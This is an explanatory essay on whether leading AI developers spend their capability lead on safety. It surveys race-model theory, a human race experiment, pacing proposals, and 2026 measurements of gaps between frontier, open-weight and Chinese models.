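# Spending a capability lead on safety: do AI leaders slow down when they are ahead?

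## What does it mean to spend a capability lead on safety?

An AI developer's capability lead is the distance between its best AI system and anyone else's, usually given as the time the nearest rival needs to match it. A developer with a six-month lead can wait for up to six months and still be first. Spending the lead on safety means accepting a smaller one in exchange for more precaution. The developer might postpone some work until it understands the risks better, or move people and computing power from making its systems more capable to making them safe. If this delays it by two months, its lead shrinks to four months.

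One plan for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI depends on this trade. Under the plan, a careful developer gets ahead first and slows down later, when the danger is greatest. This lead-then-slow strategy gives people who fear the technology a reason to build it, because if they hold back from the start, somebody less careful may be in front when caution matters most. Whether leaders do slow down is a factual question, but "slowing down" can mean several things, some of which cost a developer only money.

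### How a developer builds a model

The argument mostly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Their training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict data, mainly text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Training produces a long list of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a theft can erase a lead that took a year to build.

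A company's staff can use a finished model before any customer does. This internal deployment matters a great deal now because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) shows. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI to build better AI. If it led to very fast progress, the result would be an intelligence explosion, and many advocates of the lead-then-slow strategy want to save their lead for that period.

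The main safety problem in this debate is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Safety work also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring what they do and securing their weights.

### Five ways to spend a lead

A leader can delay releasing a finished model, deploying it internally, or starting a training run. It can also move staff or computing power to safety, or share safety work and access with rivals. Some of these options use up much more of the lead than others.

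Holding back a release is the most visible of these and often gives up the least lead. The company loses sales, and perhaps customers, to a rival with a worse product on the market. But its researchers can immediately use the finished model to write code and prepare the next one, while rivals can neither study it nor train their own models on its answers. The company may end up further ahead than if it had released at once. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore treats slowing development and withholding finished models as separate matters. Revenue pays for computing power, however, so a long enough delay in sales will eventually slow research too.

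A company that also keeps its own researchers from using the new model gives up more. It can do this by setting a waiting period after training during which nobody may use the model to improve later ones. How much the company gives up depends on how much the model would have helped. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, a three-month wait forgoes three months' worth of progress at the old speed. The wait mostly keeps the company from extending its lead if its rival has only weak models to work with, but it shrinks the existing lead if the rival is already using models that are nearly as good.

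Delaying a training run comes closest to the simple picture of six months minus two, since the next model arrives later by roughly the length of the delay. But the developer can lose less time than the delay lasts, because its engineers can keep improving the run's data and methods while the idle computers run other experiments. A developer that delays a run for two months and finds a better training method in that time may lose a few weeks, or nothing.

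When a leader moves resources to safety, the lead it gives up is harder to calculate. Suppose that progress were proportional to computing power. A leader that moved a third of its capability computing to safety for six months would then make four months' progress in that time and give up two months of lead. Real research progresses less regularly, and safety work and capability work overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate the two in a way that would hold up even if companies relabeled their work. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as something else. They observe that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does. A narrower rule,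 however, lets companies put their remaining computing power into safety.

A leader can give up almost none of its lead by sharing, or nearly all of it, depending on what it shares. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety measures is plausibly good for both people now alive and future generations. He worried more about openness with source code and scientific results, because it could narrow the gap between competitors. A rival trying to build a stronger model gets a lot of help from unrestricted access to the leader's model, but little from a method for catching a model in a lie.

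### Slowing alone, pausing together and pacing

This kind of slowdown is unilateral, because a developer can do all of it whatever its rivals do. If rivals instead agree to a pause and everyone stops for six months, the leader restarts with the lead it had. One such plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Participants don't need a lead to join such a deal, but they do need a way to check that the others have slowed down too.

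Pacing means limiting the rate of AI progress without stopping it, usually through common rules, which may have the force of law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits with government support, and governments to attempt a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The coordinated steps are attractive because they would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Common rules would let a leader keep the lead that it would give up by slowing down alone.

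A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, falls somewhere in between. As Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt "common limits", based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Companies would reach the limits at different times, so a leader that arrived first, with its safety work unfinished, would be spending its lead by waiting while the others caught up.

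If one developer stops, others might stop too. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued in the summer of 2026 that the danger had become great enough that anyone at a frontier company should stop capability research, partly because each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next. Mowshowitz did not think that point had come, but said he was "a lot less confident about this" than he had been two weeks earlier. If Irving is right, a leader that slows down alone may lose less of its lead than the simple subtraction suggests, because its rival may slow down too.

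### Early statements of the plan

The six-month lead goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), though Bostrom's example was a hypothetical project six months ahead in another technology, whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into software. If the first emulated people were careful and cooperative, and ran 100,000 times faster than ordinary humans, they could work on the problem of controlling AI for "fifty millennia before facing competition from other emulations". The numbers are fanciful, but they illustrate that a lead's value depends on how much safety work fits into it, which its length in months doesn't measure.

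Bostrom calls it desirable for a leading AI developer to know it is ahead, because it then knows that "it has some margin for additional safety precautions". But he adds that a developer has a reason to cut back on safety if it learns it is behind. In the race model he presents, better information about everyone's position makes the outcome more dangerous overall.

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness explains why a developer might need its lead late in development. Some part of the mechanism for controlling an AI system may be impossible to invent or install until the rest of the system exists. If that part takes, say, six months, a leader in a close race might be unable to "slow down or pause without abandoning its lead to a competitor", and in a large enough field at least one competitor would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Bostrom also thought a lead could help without a pause.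 If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large enough lead can use the slow one until better control methods remove the handicap.

Bostrom returned to the timing in a later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which weighs the risks of AI against the lives it might save among people now alive. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarizes his advice for many of his scenarios as moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing for weeks or months before deploying it, because safety research should progress fastest when there is a real system to study. The advice depends on that assumption and on his choice to count the interests of people now alive.

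In March 2022, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described a possible pause on *DeepMind: The Podcast*. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to hit pause at any point. "Potentially," he answered. He said that in the "gray zone" shortly before human-level AI, the best course might be "to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems", analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically where their limits lay. He wanted the world's best minds on the problem, "Avengers assembled", and had already talked to the mathematician Terence Tao about it. He did not mention a lead, which DeepMind would have needed only if it paused alone. A reader of the transcript asked whether he meant that DeepMind would stop by itself or that everyone would, and the interview does not make this clear.

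By 2026 Hassabis was asking for a collective arrangement. In a conversation hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and of a race to the bottom among the top laboratories. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July he proposed a body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. A critic in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* objected that the plan seemed to focus on public release and might not cover internal deployment, "where much of the risk is". Delaying a release also gives up little of a laboratory's lead, because the laboratory can keep using the model internally.

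Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and lets its holder "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. He had in mind delaying for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or devoting a large fraction of computing power to alignment research. A two-year lead would leave room for this, but with a two-month lead, he wrote, "we have no margin at all for safety". He thought the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because the first country to break it would gain too much, and he warned that China could steal American algorithms and weights unless the companies guarded them better.

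Aschenbrenner uses "we" to mean the United States and its democratic allies, and a national lead can be very different from a company's. Suppose three American companies are within weeks of one another and the best Chinese developer is a year behind. The country then has a year to spend, but no single company has more than a few weeks. To use the year, the companies would need an agreement among themselves or a government order. Either would be easier to get than a treaty with China, but a company with a substantial lead of its own could slow down without any such coordination.

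### Four questions for each case

A company that delays something and gives safety as the reason has not necessarily spent a lead. It may not have had one, since developers also hold back products that are not ready. Outsiders often struggle to tell. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible for a company that wants to keep its lead, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how large the lead is.

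A developer acts on the lead it believes it has, which may differ from its actual lead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the danger that a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. Such a developer may spend months on capability that it could have spent on safety.

A company that delays releasing a model may give up months of its lead, revenue, or very little, and the announcement seldom makes clear which. If the company kept using the model to build the next one, what it gave up was mainly commercial.

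Whether a delay improves safety depends on what people do with the time. Amodei asks those who called for a pause in 2023, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. A delay can also help if people outside the developer use it to repair vulnerable software, or if governments use it to write rules.

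## What do race models predict a leader will do?

The best-known formal model of an AI race predicts that a leader will take precautions in proportion to its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

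A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, complete safety reduces a developer's capability by one unit, so one unit corresponds to the delay that complete safety would cause. If that delay is ten months, a lead of 0.3 is a three-month lead.

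### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by L. If the leader wins with safety level s, the follower can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), since it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI works and nothing when it doesn't. The follower could win instead by choosing a safety level just below s − L. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − L, and that would also be its payoff. Cutting corners to win therefore pays when

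s − L > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > L/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to do this, so it chooses s = L/e. Once its lead L is as large as e, it can choose complete safety. The paper gives the same formula for the top team.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the risk to 40%. The follower then gains nothing by cutting safety to win, because winning at a safety level of 0.3 and letting the leader win are both worth 0.3 to it. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would expect from losing. A developer that needs ten months for complete safety must be ten months ahead of its rival if e = 1, but only five months ahead if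 e = 0.5.

The leader uses up its whole lead in both examples. At e = 0.5, its precautions slow it by twice its lead, which is possible only because the follower also takes precautions, at a level of 0.3. A team in this model gets nothing extra for finishing far ahead, so unless it has already reached complete safety, it slows down until its rival is about to overtake it. A real developer that kept half its lead in reserve would therefore be less careful than the model predicts.

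The formula also gives only the most cautious of the possible outcomes. If both teams choose their safety levels at the same time, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5 could settle anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. For example, if the leader chose 0.4 and the follower chose 0.1, the leader couldn't become any safer without losing, and the follower would have no reason to change its level either. A leader may therefore take fewer precautions than its lead allows because it expects a careless rival.

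### More teams and more information

Extra competitors shrink the lead. The average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. If μ = 1, the average lead falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. Since the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, the average risk of disaster at e = 1 rises from 67% to 83%.

Better information can make the race more dangerous, as Bostrom also wrote in *Superintelligence*. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster at e = 1. A larger μ means that teams differ more in capability, so cutting corners makes less difference to who wins.

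| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When μ is large, a reckless team is then unlikely to win, because it would win only if every other team were weak too. If all capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. This adds danger because the strong team would have been careful if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

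This result has exceptions. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. Publishing the state of the race can therefore lower the risk if the rivals don't dislike each other much and cutting corners matters more than skill.

### What the model assumes about a leader

In the model, teams race only once, but real developers build one AI system after another, so a leader can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again. The model's teams also earn nothing before the finish, while a real leader may have profits that it could lose through a slowdown or a disaster.

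The leader in the two-team example knows exactly how far ahead it is, and its lead stays the same until it chooses to use it for safety. If a rival can copy or steal part of the lead, the leader has less to use. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 that shrinks to 0.2 before the precautions are due allows a safety level of only 0.2. A leader that expects this has a reason to use its lead early, which conflicts with saving it for the most dangerous period.

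Later models drop some of these assumptions, and several of them change the prediction.

### Luck and mistaken beliefs

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), so a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in score makes victory much more likely. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity. This gives some support for choosing the most cautious outcome in the original model.

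More luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve the odds of winning. Luck also changes the effect of making capabilities public. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a score advantage of 0.1 gives its holder at least about a 65% chance of winning. When the chance is lower, public knowledge makes the race safer on balance, because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less. So whether outsiders should want AI companies to reveal their positions depends on how predictable research is.

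A leader that doesn't know it is ahead may behave like a follower. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile programme as an example. By 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model up to that point, but the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Mistaken beliefs can therefore explain only part of the build-up.

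They also consider races in which even the loser's work can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. A leading AI company has a similar problem if it expects a careless rival to reach the same dangerous capabilities a few months later.

### Followers that gamble or give up

In the 2013 model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find conditions under which a tie is safer. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by chance. In each period, each state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. If enmity is high and the follower's technology has a fair chance of working, the follower gambles on it at once.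 The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, both can compete with versions they understand better.

The results differ because a follower that is far behind always has some chance of winning by luck in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it can't win however much it neglects safety. A lead makes the race safer when the follower is too weak to gamble or doesn't mind losing much.

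Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both sides can settle on holding back their most powerful technology if using it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both use it immediately if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both sides to use it. Further improvements would lower the chance of disaster, because both sides would already be using the technology. An AI leader that spends its lead on safety work, especially if it shares the results, could similarly encourage a rival to use technology it had been holding back.

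Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the size of the gap between the two determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for the lead-then-slow strategy. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Rivals that are nearly level tend to race, because each fears that the other will get there first. A state with a clear lead may pause even though its rival keeps racing, provided that the leader is still likely to win and fears a catastrophe enough. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause even without a lead.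 The size of the lead therefore matters most for states with a moderate fear of catastrophe.

Economists have studied similar questions for decades in models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that followers become discouraged in some of these models and leapfrog the leader in others. If a follower gives up once it is far enough behind, the leader can slow down without risking its lead. If one good idea can put the follower ahead, even a long lead offers little protection. The danger may be greatest between these cases. Stafford and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting when a follower is close to giving up, because a little extra speed could then decide the race.

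### Companies that earn profits and can change their minds

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that already make money. Each firm chooses how fast to develop and can stop and restart at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, whatever the firms do. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

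If the risk is low compared with the profits from further progress, both firms race. If the risk is high enough, a leader may slow down and let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety improves. The leader then gives up its whole lead, much as in the 2013 model, but here it does so because it wants its profits to last and expects its rival to want the same.

For risks in between, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one example, the leader has reached the limit of what is safe and the rival is slightly behind. Racing on is worth 0.3448 for each unit of the leader's current profit. If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than from racing on. If the rival slows down too once it catches up, the leader gets about 0.370, which is 7% more. The leader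 therefore does better to slow down if it thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the rival will do the same. These odds depend on invented numbers, but they illustrate how a temporary slowdown can be a mistake if the rival doesn't slow down too, even when the leader loses little by it.

In the model, a leader keeps racing if its capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle. Slowing down would mean giving up growth, and its existing systems would remain dangerous during the long time it took safety to catch up. A developer that plans to slow down only when the danger is greatest might therefore no longer want to by then.

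Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder as well. If a firm can develop and use models in secret for months, it can break an understanding and build a lead before its rival reacts. For intermediate risks, the firms can sustain a slow pace only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each company could shorten it. Publicity is useful here because each firm can check that the other has slowed down, whereas in the 2013 model it can be harmful because strong teams learn how close the race is.

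*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, examines permanent stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If each finds out only after a delay, each prefers to stop second, and both may continue until disaster strikes. Strong enough doubts about whether the rival would ever stop have the same effect. In this model, a leader needs its rival to see when it stops and to believe that it would, and a large lead doesn't help with either.

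### Do rivals follow when one company slows down?

Models disagree about how rivals respond when a leader is cautious. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they race even though they expect success to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. But if one firm credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the 2013 model, by contrast, too much caution by the leader tempts the follower to cut corners and win.

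*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but by less, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

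The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. The model can therefore show what would follow if companies were racing that hard, but it isn't evidence that they are. It also has no established leader, so it applies best to companies that are almost level.

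In one of its calculations, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22.1, rather than the 36 expected from simple proportion. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that total computing power keeps growing in the meantime and that doubling the amount used for research less than doubles its speed. If these assumptions are about right, a leader could move half the computing power it uses for capability research to safety and give up only about four months of its lead.

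### What people do in a simulated race

All these models assume that decision-makers work out what is best for them, but people in experiments often don't. Earlier experiments on contests found that people tend to take larger risks when they are unlikely to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people, who were recruited online and paired to play a game about technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize.

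A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

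They then looked for other patterns and found one that resembles what the theory predicts. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The evidence for this is weak, because the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent showed no sign of easing off when they had a bigger lead, and chose Unsafe slightly more often.

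The rules also gave leaders a special reason to be careful. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player far behind had little to fear from choosing Unsafe. But an AI disaster like those in the theoretical models would also harm the follower. Some of the caution players showed when ahead may therefore come from the game's design, and it is hard to say how much of that caution would carry over to a company with investors and a board.

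*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests frontier language models in the same game and in a version with more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, which is a reason to be cautious about using models in place of human decision-makers.

The opponent's last choice was the most reliable predictor of a human player's next one. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe than if the opponent had also chosen Safe.

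## How long are the leads, and how quickly do they disappear?

In a race model, the distance between teams is known, but real developers and outsiders have to estimate it, mostly from test scores. Based on public scores in 2026, the top American companies were weeks apart. The best AI models that anyone could download were three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test.

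### Measuring a lead

The usual way to measure a lead is to find when the leader first reached the follower's best score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

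The 31 points between them are harder to interpret than the 93 days. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether the step from 337 to 368 is larger than the one before it. Days avoid that problem, but they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A leader that wants to slow down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach 368. If the follower improves half as fast as the leader did, it will need about twice the 93 days.

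The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Those figures are older than Raschka's, but the difference between the public and private results suggests that followers look closer on tests they can prepare for. Models also look level when they all score near a test's maximum, even if one is much better. METR's researchers warn in the title of a November update that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

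Developers can still use pretraining loss, which falls as a model improves, to track progress after their models have mastered a benchmark. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss, although he acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

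Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on his article by 极客慢生活 (2026), lists three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, with almost the same loss (0.902 to 0.904) but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

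Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models improve in ways that loss does not measure. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

Outsiders also can't use the two published curves to work out how far apart OpenAI and Anthropic are. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to test every company's models. Auditors would still have to look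 for manipulation, because a company could, for instance, train a very capable model never to write the letter Z, which would make its measured loss infinite.

### Public models and private ones

All the public comparisons measure from release dates, but companies finish models before they release them. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while its rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it at once, the public gap is one month but the real gap is four. If the rival waits instead, the public gap is too long. Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model that was ahead of everything the company had released.

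A company sees its own private models but only its rivals' public ones. If it compares the two, it will overestimate its lead by however long its rivals hold their models back.

### The gaps in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, shows OpenAI and Google passing each other at short intervals in scores up to May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on 5 February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks after that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 156.2 in mid-April, eight weeks after Gemini had passed that level. The margins of error are several points wide, so we can't tell from these scores who was really ahead. By December Anthropic led Raschka's index. By contrast, no public model matched GPT-4 for most of a year after March 2023.

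Barry gives a separate figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model in that area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Follower and leader | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 8 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
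| Best open-weight models behind best closed models, on average | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model behind closed models in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, behind Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, behind Claude Fable 5 | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

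The gap between open and closed models is currently almost the same as the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. On Raschka's index, China's best public model is therefore at most 93 days behind. The two gaps matter for different reasons. A Chinese company that catches up is one more competitor, but an open-weight model that catches up gives everyone the capability, and nobody can recall it.

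Lagging models can already do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet sent to users.

These gaps move in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the figure rose to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI can complete, and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. A leader that plans a slowdown when its lead is large may lose half of that lead within a month.

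### How a lead leaks

If a leader publishes a method, rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Even without the method, knowing that something is possible is sometimes enough for them to reproduce it. OpenAI didn't publish the training method behind o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Yet DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model of the same kind, was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

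Staff who move to a competitor take knowledge that isn't in any paper, including a sense of which promising ideas failed. A company can't prevent this by forbidding them to take documents.

A follower can also ask the leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, a technique called distillation. A developer can prevent this by withholding a model, but it can't do much to protect the models it already sells.

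Theft of the weights is the most complete leak. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and wouldn't necessarily know how to build the next one. But if the model is good at AI research, the thief can use it to help build the next one.

A leader therefore needs good security to be able to spend its lead. A company that waits six months must keep its model and methods secret for that long. If thieves had a 10% chance of success each month, they would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in that time. If they did succeed, the company would have given up half a year of progress only to end up level with a competitor that may be less careful. Faster development gives some protection because a stolen model soon becomes obsolete, but a leader that slows down loses that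 protection. It has to improve its security before it slows down, and that work uses up some of the lead.

The type of slowdown affects how much there is to steal. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies stop training stronger models but keep looking for better training methods, they will accumulate unused advances. If these were leaked or stolen, a competitor that had not slowed down could use them at once. The company that found them could also catch up quickly if it stopped holding back. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because the time gained can be worth more than the faster progress later, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

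### Faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

A lead's length in months depends on how fast all the developers are progressing, and in November 2026 METR published evidence that two of the leaders had sped up. To assess Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

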